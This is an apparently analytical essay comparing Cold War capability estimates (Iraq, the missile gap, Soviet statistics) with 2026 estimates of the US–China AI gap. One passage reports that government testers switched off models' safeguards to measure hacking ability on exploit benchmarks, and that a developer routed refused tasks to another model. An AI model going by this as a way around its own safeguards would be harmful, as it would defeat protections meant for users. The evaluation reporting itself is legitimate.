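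In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq tried but failed to show that it had complied, and she rejects the idea that it was deliberately bluffing. Iraq had secretly destroyed hidden weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so it could not easily prove that they were gone. A full account would also have exposed earlier lies, with no guarantee that sanctions would then end. Saddam's officials feared punishment and did not always trust his orders to cooperate. Some withheld documents or gave incomplete answers, and inspectors understandably took this as a sign that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

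Braut-Hegghammer's account explains more of what Iraq did over those twelve years, including its decision to readmit inspectors in late 2002 and give them a declaration of about 12,000 pages. A leader who relied on doubt about his weapons would have had little reason to cooperate like this, except under the threat of invasion. But Saddam could have wanted inspectors to clear Iraq and still been reluctant to reveal its weakness to Iran. The remark to his inner circle is good evidence that he was reluctant, but weaker evidence that this reluctance guided Iraqi policy throughout.

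If Saddam did rely on doubt about his weapons, he needed Iran and the United States to draw different conclusions from it. Doubt could deter Iran, which might have attacked a weak Iraq, but it also gave the United States a reason to invade, because the United States wanted to remove a threat. Debs and Monteiro's explanation of the war doesn't require Saddam to have bluffed. As Jelnov and colleagues summarise it, Iraq could not commit itself to staying unarmed, and the United States could not be certain that Iraq wasn't arming.

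### How far the analogy extends to AI

Doubt about a country's AI capabilities could deter rivals in the same way. Suppose a rival would gain 1 from a confrontation if the country's secret AI systems were no better than its public ones, and lose 4 if they could disable the rival's military networks. The rival would hold back if it saw more than a 20 percent chance that they could, so a country without such systems would gain by keeping its laboratories closed. A country that had them might also stay quiet, because showing off a model that could break into military networks might make others think it reckless, as A does when B reveals its weapons. However, a rival that fears falling permanently behind may respond to the same suspicion with sabotage.

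Israel's policy also relied on nuclear explosions being hard to hide. Israel could not easily break a promise not to test without being noticed, even though it and the United States disagreed about what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons. AI has no comparable event. Developers test models privately every day, and a new benchmark record rarely shows whether a model is militarily important. Two governments that wanted a bargain like Nixon and Meir's would first have to agree on what counts as revealing a capability.

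In the nuclear models, a state is either armed or unarmed, and an inspection reveals which. AI capability is a matter of degree, and inspectors can't rule out hidden systems. A weak country might therefore admit inspectors and still keep some of the doubt about its capabilities that protects it from rivals. But if that doubt became dangerous, as it did for Iraq, the country would also find it harder to prove that it had nothing hidden. The doubt may not last long either, because a secret model gives no advantage once a competitor releases an equally capable one.

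Commercial developers have a strong reason to end the ambiguity. Baliga and Sjöström note that ambiguity breaks down if the benefits of being known to have a weapon are too large. If the sales and investment that publicity brings are worth more than secrecy, every developer with a strong model will advertise it, and listeners can again conclude that the silent ones don't have one. A military laboratory with no customers can stay silent more easily, but rivals can still use its country's commercial models to estimate its minimum capability.

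AI models are also much easier to copy than bombs. Vanunu's photographs exposed Israel's weapons but didn't give anyone else a bomb. If an employee leaked a model's weights, anyone with enough chips could use the model and find out what it does. That would end most of the doubt about the model and give its capabilities to people who had never agreed to keep quiet.

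## How the bomber gap and missile gap were made

Many Americans feared first a "bomber gap", a Soviet lead in aircraft that could reach the United States, and then a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Neither lead existed. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about missiles it had barely begun to deploy, and many Americans believed it. American intelligence at one point forecast 140 to 200 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1961, but the true number was four. Soviet deception caused part of the error, American analysts added to it, and people in Washington who benefited from it kept it going.

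### The Soviet bluff

On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow counted 28 of the new Bison bombers flying past in three groups. According to a popular account, ten bombers flew over, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so that 18 looked like 28. In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali describes a trick of this kind as fact. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a history of the episode reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that nobody has ever confirmed it. The Soviet Union may simply have flown every Bison it had.

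The missile claims began with real achievements. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. That December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) observed that past Soviet statements of this type had "generally been based on actual performance or assured capability". This record gave American analysts a sensible reason to believe the next claim. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". In a paper that June, the CIA accepted the claim as fact.

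Sputnik was good evidence that Soviet engineers could build a very large rocket, but not of how many missiles were ready to fire. The first Soviet ICBM used a fuel that couldn't stay in the missile for long, and it needed an enormous amount of support equipment. In a September 1961 estimate, American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles and to hurry the development of a smaller successor (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian).

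*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) describes the Soviet claims as an attempt to deceive the West and gain political advantage from strategic weapons. Khrushchev wanted concessions, above all over Berlin, without fighting for them. Naftali, drawing on records of the Soviet leadership's meetings, adds a defensive motive. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to spend more on consumer goods, cut his conventional forces and rely on missiles that would take years to develop. He feared that if the United States discovered Soviet weakness before the missiles were ready, it would take advantage. Another historian on the panel, John Prados, says that Khrushchev could also learn what American intelligence believed, because a Soviet spy on the staff of the Joint Chiefs had access to its estimates.

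### How a fly-past became 500 bombers

US Air Force intelligence assumed that the 28 Bisons were about half of those already built. Its analysts then estimated how many more the Fili plant in Moscow, which made all of them, could produce. They calculated the plant's floor space from German reconnaissance photographs from the Second World War. They assumed that it worked two shifts, that it would become more efficient at the rate American aircraft companies expected, and that a second plant would follow. In 1956 the National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

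American targeting studies had found that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy the targets analysts thought it wanted to hit. Kaplan argues that this made the figure hard to change, because anyone who proposed a much lower one was also questioning the agencies' beliefs about Soviet aims.

The CIA's economic division, which was more used to studying Soviet economic figures and factory markings, challenged the official estimate of Bison bomber production. Long-range photographs of the bombers showed tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The division concluded that the plant built Bisons in batches of five, rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed, so output was about half the official estimate.

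The Air Force objected that the sample was too small. If the batches contained ten aircraft, and each was equally likely to appear in a photograph, three sightings would all fall in the first half of a batch one time in eight. With ten sightings, that would happen about one time in a thousand, so the objection depended on how many tail numbers the CIA had. The CIA also had production dates, which showed that about as much time had passed between aircraft 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31. That left too little time to build the six missing aircraft.

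*The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) puts the Soviet long-range bomber force at 138 in October 1962. The agencies had dropped their forecast of 500 bombers long before then. Kaplan finds that after Sputnik they decided the Soviet Union was building missiles instead of bombers, but kept the number and forecast 500 missiles.

### How a measure of capacity became a forecast

The December 1957 estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs two or three years after deploying its first ten. The analysts chose 500 "arbitrarily" as their definition of a substantial force. The next estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, repeated the number in August 1958. In a footnote, the analysts explained that 500 was how many missiles the Soviet Union could produce and deploy, not how many it was likely to have. They also admitted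 that they had no direct evidence of preparations for production or deployment. In the public argument that followed, people treated the estimate of what the Soviet Union could have as a prediction of what it would have.

Counting Soviet missile tests was one way to check the forecast. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the agency was undercounting Soviet ICBM tests. It had detected only six, while Convair's experience suggested that a missile needed at least 20 before it was ready for use. Lanphier was right that six tests didn't fit the forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960, but the mistake was in the forecast rather than the CIA's count.

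A year later the Soviet Union had carried out 25 tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of outside experts had expected. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace, and the agencies began to estimate what the Soviet Union intended to build. The table shows how far the forecasts then fell. Most of its figures come from an internal CIA history that Bird and Bird also reprint. The estimates of 1957, 1958 and August 1960 count missiles, and the others count launchers.

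| Date of estimate | Main figure for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy | Main figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | Same | Same | None |
| August 1958 | 500 possible in 1961 or 1962 | Same | Same | None |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of main range | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | About 50 | 400 |
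| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | Same as main figure | 75–125 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | | | **91** |

The agencies had trouble interpreting their failure to find new launch sites. By April 1960 a joint group had examined about 95 suspected sites, confirmed only the known test range, and rated four others as possible. Air Force officers replied that U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Some in Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

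Suppose spy planes had photographed a quarter of the places where a missile base could be. If the Soviet Union had two bases, the planes would miss both 56 percent of the time. If it had 20, they would miss them all only 0.3 percent of the time. Finding no bases was therefore weak evidence against a small force but strong evidence against a large one, unless the bases were well hidden or happened to lie where no plane had flown. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a programme as large as forecast would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide.

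The first successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Further satellite photographs that summer showed that many suspected sites had no missiles, and in September US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25.

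The figure of four came from later analysis of the whole Soviet programme. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that also warns against talk of an AI race, quotes former government adviser Daniel Ellsberg as saying that the 1961 estimate gave exactly four. The declassified estimate shows he was mistaken.

Over the same summer, the agencies barely changed their estimate of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles. In both June and September they put the number at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Europe, and satellite photographs strongly supported this. They had also watched Soviet crews test these missiles hundreds of times. The same analysts, with the same view of Soviet aims, did much better where they had plenty of evidence.

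### Why the agencies disagreed

In August 1960 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The estimate containing these forecasts carried 36 dissenting footnotes. The agencies had largely the same evidence, although the Air Force had been slow to share its list of suspected launch sites. Each service's forecast suited its own interests. A large Soviet force justified more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would operate, while the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for the same money.

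Prados reports a kinder explanation from Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who wrote many of the estimates. Stoertz thought the Army and Navy took a more mature view because they were much older services. Kaplan calls this "kind of nonsense". Prados adds that the CIA had its own interest, because it was trying to establish itself in military analysis, which the armed services regarded as their territory.

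Budgets can't explain the whole error, because the CIA didn't buy missiles and its estimates were still far too high. Nearly everyone in American intelligence believed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American nuclear forces in a surprise attack. A handful of missiles would be useless for that, so analysts hesitated to forecast so few. The agencies' numbers differed partly because the Air Force thought the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority, while the others thought it would settle for less.

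The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but their colleagues paid them little attention, partly because their motive was so obvious. The Navy also had a poor record, because its intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. A motive to give a low figure is a reason to put less weight on it, but doesn't make a higher figure more likely to be right. Averaging the agencies' forecasts in August 1960 wouldn't have given the right answer either. Even the lowest figure for mid-1961, about 50, was more than ten times the real number, because all the agencies had started from much the same belief about Soviet aims.

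### Who used the gap in Washington

In 1957 President Eisenhower asked a panel led by H. Rowan Gaither to study shelters against nuclear attack. The Gaither report, which he received that November, went beyond shelters to warn that the Soviet Union might soon be able to disarm the United States in a surprise attack, and it called for more missiles and much higher military spending. The panel relied on Air Force figures, and Kaplan writes that its members could not have known how little evidence supported those figures. Eisenhower kept the report secret and set most of it aside, but its conclusions leaked to the press.

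Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, knew that the forecast of 500 missiles might be wrong, so they checked whether their conclusions would still hold with 250 or 150. They thought this was more than cautious. But after 1958 they received estimates only from the Air Force, and didn't know that other agencies were forecasting as few as 50.

Air Force officers also leaked their estimates to journalists and politicians. Lanphier took his complaint to Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to run for president in 1960. If people believed in the gap, Convair could expect missile contracts and Symington would have a campaign issue.

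Eisenhower had good reason to be sceptical, because he had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap and learned how analysts had produced it. But he couldn't publish his best evidence without revealing the U-2 flights, which he had kept secret even from Congress. In January 1960 his defence secretary announced that there was no missile gap, because the estimates were now based on what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. The new method was better, but to suspicious senators it looked as if the administration had changed the method to get the answer it wanted.

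John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, and historians still argue about whether he believed in it. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that Dulles briefed Kennedy for more than two hours on 23 July 1960, on subjects including Soviet missiles. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, asserts that CIA briefers told Kennedy during the campaign that there was no gap. Reeves therefore accuses Kennedy of lying in February 1961, when he told reporters as president that it was too early to judge whether there was one.

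Day is more cautious, arguing that Kennedy knew what the intelligence agencies disagreed about but that conclusive evidence arrived only in late 1961. The estimate that appeared nine days after the briefing supports this view, because the CIA still expected 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. Even an honest summary of the CIA's opinion would have given Kennedy reason to worry. The case against him is stronger for the period after the election, since Reeves reports that Eisenhower told him the day before he took office that there was no gap.

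Khrushchev's American audience included people who gained if others believed him, among them Air Force generals, missile makers and the opposition party. The theory of cheap talk usually assumes that listeners want to know the truth, but these listeners had little reason to look for flaws in his claims. They repeated the claims to voters and legislators who had no means of checking. A false claim can last a long time when both the speaker and part of the audience benefit from it.

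These interests mattered most while the evidence was thin. Most of the agencies stopped claiming a missile gap within four months in 1961, although military budgets still depended on the Soviet threat. Only the Air Force still claimed one, and even it cut its estimate from at least 120 launchers to about 50. Overestimates did not depend on Khrushchev's boasts, since the Air Force had estimated 500 Soviet bombers without them.

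### What the bluff cost the Soviet Union

Naftali thinks that Khrushchev did not foresee that his bluff would encourage the United States to build more weapons and leave the Soviet Union further behind. After the ICBM test and Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (Preble, 2004) argues that the Kennedy administration kept the myth of a missile gap going to justify a military build-up. Within months of taking office, the administration won defence budget increases of more than 15 percent. By October 1962 the United States had 203 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 36.

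The build-up continued after the gap disappeared, so the bluff can't have been its only cause. Kaplan says the White House wanted 600 of the new Minuteman missiles, the Joint Chiefs of Staff 2,000 and Strategic Air Command 10,000. When Kennedy asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why he had chosen 1,000, McNamara replied that he couldn't get the Chiefs any lower.

In late 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was ahead. Khrushchev had relied on the Americans not finding out how weak he was, and he had some reason to fear what they might do once they knew. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a meeting in July 1961 at which military and intelligence leaders presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise nuclear attack. Some of these leaders apparently thought the United States might have a large enough missile lead to carry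 one out in late 1963.

Naftali believes this insecurity was the main reason Khrushchev put pressure on the United States around the world in 1962, which led to the Cuban missile crisis. A CIA study treats the Cuban venture and the false missile claims as substitutes for a crash ICBM programme, and concludes that both failed. Kennedy might have reduced the danger by telling Khrushchev privately that he knew the missile claims were false. He had a secret channel for such messages, but Naftali finds no sign that anyone in the administration suggested using it.

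### The later underestimates

The September 1961 estimate correctly predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when there were 91. The agencies also judged that the Soviet Union could add 100 or possibly 150 a year after that. In late 1963, after technical problems had interrupted the Soviet programme, they lowered their near-term forecast. Their new estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, put the number of working launchers that October at between 105 and 120.

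By October 1972 the number of Soviet missile launchers had reached 1,527, according to a later American estimate released by The Black Vault, a website of declassified documents. The Soviet Union had added nearly 160 a year for nine years, faster than the highest rate analysts had thought feasible in 1961. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, one of the RAND strategists who had relied on the inflated forecasts of the 1950s, accused the CIA of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployment.

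Forecasting was difficult partly because analysts were trying to predict decisions that Soviet leaders might not yet have made, as the September 1961 estimate acknowledged. The American build-up may have spurred the Soviet Union to match it, although some historians think the Soviets would have built the missiles anyway. Embarrassment over the missile gap could also have made analysts too cautious. Cutting every forecast of Soviet strength in response to that episode would have made the underestimates of the 1960s worse.

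## Rival estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI

Between November 2025 and November 2026, people who follow AI closely described Chinese models as anywhere from "nanoseconds" to nine months behind American ones. They use different units, tests and models, whereas the agencies that disagreed about Soviet missiles were counting the same thing. Two honest analysts can therefore report lags of six weeks and six months for the same Chinese model. Many of the people making these estimates also had something to gain from a large or a small gap.

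### Who gave which estimate

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, gave the shortest estimate. On 5 November 2025 he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", then issued a statement calling it "nanoseconds behind America", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*. A week earlier he had said in Washington that "we are well ahead today". The US government was barring Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, a market he valued at $50 billion, and he was complaining about new state regulations. A tiny American lead would make both the sales ban and the regulations harder to defend.

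On 1 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). It published its method along with the estimate.

Most of the other estimates followed the release of Kimi K3 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead "gone". Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank in Washington, wrote that China had caught up and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce quotes his report in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

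Tarun Chhabra, head of national security policy at Anthropic, disagreed. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast recorded soon after K3 appeared, he put the American lead at six to nine months. His OpenAI counterpart, Sasha Baker, guessed around six. Independent estimates were close to hers. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 lagged by about five months. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months behind and probably six.

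In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of "around 3 percent". Its article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) credits the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, an American financial research service. China Daily may have printed the figure for reasons of national prestige, but that wouldn't explain how the American analysts arrived at it.

| Who | When | Distance behind | Measure | Possible gain |
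|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nvidia | November 2025 | "Nanoseconds" | None given | Chip sales, lighter regulation |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks, two of them private | Evidence of American leadership |
| Fedasiuk | Mid-2026 | "A matter of weeks" | Kimi K3's performance | Attention and influence |
| Chhabra, Anthropic | Mid-2026 | 6–9 months | None given | Export controls, customers |
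| Baker, OpenAI | Mid-2026 | Around 6 months | Her "best guess" | Customers, action against copying |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | An index combining many benchmarks | Readers |
| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Judgement from many tests | Readers |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Around 3 percent | Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison | National prestige |

The motives in the last column are only plausible. Chhabra wants to keep export controls on chips, and those controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But his estimated range for the gap overlaps with estimates from people who don't sell models.

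He had less basis for saying that the lead might be about 18 months without distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Nobody can test that figure, because it depends on how Chinese models would have developed without copying. American developers, including OpenAI, had long blamed distillation for China's progress. But Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, said it couldn't explain K3's performance. His remark is somewhat more credible because it went against his employer's argument.

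A small gap can also support very different policies. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written in spring 2026, Graylin put the gap at two to three months and took this as a sign that chip controls were failing and should be narrower. Someone who wanted tighter controls could cite the same number as proof of danger. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, used K3 to argue against regulating American developers. Mowshowitz thinks both admirers of China and hawks want to hear that China has "caught up," and compares this to the missile gap.

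### Two months or eight for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI used a statistical model in which an AI model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the AI model's capability and the task's difficulty. It estimated both from which tasks each AI model solved. CAISI estimated V4's capability at 800 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on the same task were more than ten times V4's.

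Most of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's figures put V4 level with models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, and trailed it by one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-Bench Verified. The large deficits, of 14 to 17 points, were in hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench, a test of translating software between programming languages. CAISI gave each field equal weight, so its single hacking test counted three times as much as each mathematics test.

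The puzzles and PortBench were private, so V4's weaker results on them suggest that DeepSeek may have trained it on public tests or similar questions. But the private tests also require different skills from the tests V4 did well on, so CAISI's results don't show whether V4 was trained on the questions or is simply weaker at certain kinds of work.

CAISI is an interested party. NIST, its parent agency, calls it a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and the Trump administration instructed it to evaluate Chinese models. Outsiders cannot run PortBench, so they can't check it for mistakes or for tasks that happen to suit American models. The usual defense of private tests applies here, since developers could train on the questions if CAISI published them.

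CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. It reported that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which an agency trying only to belittle V4 might have left out. CAISI could still have chosen tests that put V4 at a disadvantage. An outside body could reduce that worry by holding the private questions, as the ARC Prize Foundation already does for the puzzles. Any bias could also run the other way, since an agency can win funding by making a rival look dangerous, as the US Air Force did in the 1950s.

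### Kimi K3 on different tests

Moonshot had reasons to present K3 as a triumph. Gordon (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Yet Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) said the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This admission was against the company's interest, although customers would soon have discovered the gap anyway. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks in the announcement and Sol on 19.

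A week later, British and American government testers published a much less flattering comparison. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking, which none of Moonshot's benchmarks had focused on. The Decoder reports the exact average for the leading American models on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks.

| Test | Reported by | Kimi K3 | American models |
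|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | Moonshot AI | 93.5% | Fable 5 92.6%, Sol 94.1% |
| SWE-Marathon, long programming tasks | Moonshot AI | 42 | Fable 5 35, Sol 39 |
| FrontierSWE, hard programming tasks | Moonshot AI | 81.2 | Fable 5 86.6, Sol 71.3 |
| HLE, expert questions, without tools | Moonshot AI | 43.5 | Fable 5 53.3, Sol 44.5 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | UK AISI and CAISI | 32% | Leaders' average 76% |
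| ExploitBench, attacks that could run any code | UK AISI and CAISI | 0 of 41 | Leaders' average 20 of 41 |
| Simulated attack on a company network | UK AISI and CAISI | Step 17 of 32 | Leaders' average step 28.5 |

The complaint about secret tests doesn't apply to ExploitBench, because Carnegie Mellon University developed it and made it public. K3 also finished the simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The testers called their results preliminary, and their overall cyber rating for K3 is based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

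The governments and Moonshot also handled safeguards in opposite ways. The governments switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would see weaker hacking performance. Moonshot tested Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and when the model refused a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. In a later version of *Kimi K3*, Moonshot disclosed that this happened on 35 percent of the SWE-Marathon tasks and may have lowered Fable 5's score. K3's seven-point lead on SWE-Marathon is therefore poor evidence that it is the more capable model, though the lead might still matter to customers who would meet the same refusals.

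The later version also raised Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench, another programming benchmark, from 84.6 to 88.0, which cut K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3. But Moonshot's choice of scaffold seems to have mattered little on DeepSWE, also a programming benchmark, where K3 scored 67.5 with the company's own scaffold and 67.3 with the one used for the official ranking.

### From scores to months

Even if everyone agrees on the scores, there are several ways to convert them into a time gap. scaling01 used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to place K3 between two American models released 1.2 and 1.6 months earlier, or about five to seven weeks. Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" was accurate by this measure. More than half of the index's weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems, where Chinese models do relatively well.

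Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates each model's general capability from many benchmarks, adjusting for their difficulty. Using a preliminary score for K3, scaling01 estimated a Chinese lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months by comparing K3 with the nearest American models, and 6.1 months by comparing the two countries' long-term trends. The trend comparison is less sensitive to release dates, but it would also hide a real leap by one model.

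All of these figures measure how long ago American developers reached K3's level. scaling01 also estimated how long Chinese developers will need to reach the best American model, using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April. On the existing trend, Chinese models would match it 11 months after the announcement. Anthropic's staff had been using a version since at least 24 February, and counting from then would add six weeks. Estimates of the gap based on K3 alone can therefore range from about one month to more than twelve.

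The percentage gap between two models varies from test to test. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 scored 96 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 99, so V4 was 3 percent lower. On PortBench, where the scores were 44 and 78, it was 44 percent lower. We also can't convert a percentage gap into months unless we know how fast scores are rising. If the leader has 90 points, a follower 3 percent lower has 87.3. The follower is 2.7 months behind if the best score rises by one point a month, but 5.4 months behind if it rises by half a point. As models approach full marks, the percentage gap shrinks even if the lag in months stays the same.

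This may explain part of the rapid fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figures. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports gaps of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The 3 percent gap reported in China Daily followed the release of another DeepSeek model in September.

Any single figure for the gap also averages over fields in which China may already lead. Graylin writes that two Chinese video generators, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, clearly outperform OpenAI's and Google's in independent tests. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) suggests that different Chinese companies may overtake American ones in different fields without any of them leading overall.

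### Which estimates held up

Tests from the time don't support Huang's "nanoseconds", even as a loose figure of speech. The day after he spoke, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones. UK AISI, the British government's institute, found that the best models with downloadable weights, a group in which Chinese models are prominent, were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking through most of 2025.

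The same institute found the lag had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months for DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. On the longer simulated network attack, V4 did worse than an American model seven months older, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes. That result is close to CAISI's estimate of eight months and comes from another government's institute, though the two institutes work together.

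The claim that America had lost its lead did not last. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The fall shows that several American developers had stronger models close to release in July, which a comparison of published models could not include. It doesn't show that K3 was six months behind at the time, because newer models eventually overtake every model.

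Mid-range estimates, from about four to nine months, have therefore best described the gap in general capability in mid-2026, but they may not hold for the end of the year. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, while Gul found commentators still arguing over whether the gap was weeks or months. A firmer test is close, because scaling01 forecasts that Moonshot will match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, with a likely range from early November to late February.

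## Official statistics from secretive states

Anyone can test a published model, but outsiders often have to rely on a government's own figures for its chips, data centres and AI users. Western economists faced a similar problem with the Soviet Union. Its official totals hugely exaggerated economic growth, yet most economists who studied them concluded that statisticians in Moscow had not simply invented the figures.

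### What the factory reported

A Soviet factory manager received an output target each year and a bonus for meeting it. Planners knew less than he did about what his factory could make, so they based the next target partly on his latest output. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) points out that a manager then has to weigh a higher reward now against a harder target later.

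Suppose a factory can make 120 tons in a good year and 110 in a bad one, and both are equally likely. The manager earns 10 for meeting his target and 0.2 for each extra ton. His target is 100 and this is a good year. If he makes 120 tons, he earns 14, but his next target will be 120, which he can meet only half the time, so he can expect 5 next year and 19 in all. If he stops at 105, he earns 11 now and is sure of at least 10 next year, or at least 21 in all, so he hides 15 tons of capacity.

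A manager who expected to change jobs before the new target arrived would make all 120 tons. *The Ratchet*, by Keren, Miller and Thornton, likewise finds that the Soviet bonus scheme did not always hold output below capacity, though it typically did. The planner could remove the motive to hold back output by promising not to raise the target, but would be tempted to break the promise after seeing what the factory could do. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, models a planner who revises the scheme after seeing the factory's output.

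In the Soviet Union, a bonus for meeting output targets led managers to understate what they could make and overstate what they had made. If output fell just short of the target, the manager had a reason to report goods that didn't exist. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed former Soviet managers in the early 1950s, described both habits.

Padding explains less of the exaggerated growth than one might expect, because it raises reported growth only while the percentage of padding is rising. If every factory overstates its output by 5 percent every year, the total is always 5 percent too high but its growth rate is correct. Inventing goods also causes trouble when a customer is waiting for them, but officials in Uzbekistan still reported huge amounts of imaginary cotton in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

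### How growth swelled without a lie

Soviet planners could count coal in tons, but they needed prices to add up tractors, lathes and shoes. As Harrison (2000) explains in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*, they used the "unchanged" prices of 1926/27 so that factories couldn't meet their targets just by charging more. New products had no 1926/27 price, so they usually entered the statistics at the price of their first months of production, when costs were high and years of inflation had already raised prices.

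A hypothetical economy makes cloth and, from 1935, electric motors. Its statistics still value cloth at the old price of 1 ruble a bolt, although by 1935 a bolt sells for 3 rubles. They value motors at their 1935 price of 300 rubles. A motor therefore sells for as much as 100 bolts of cloth but counts as much as 300 bolts in the statistics.

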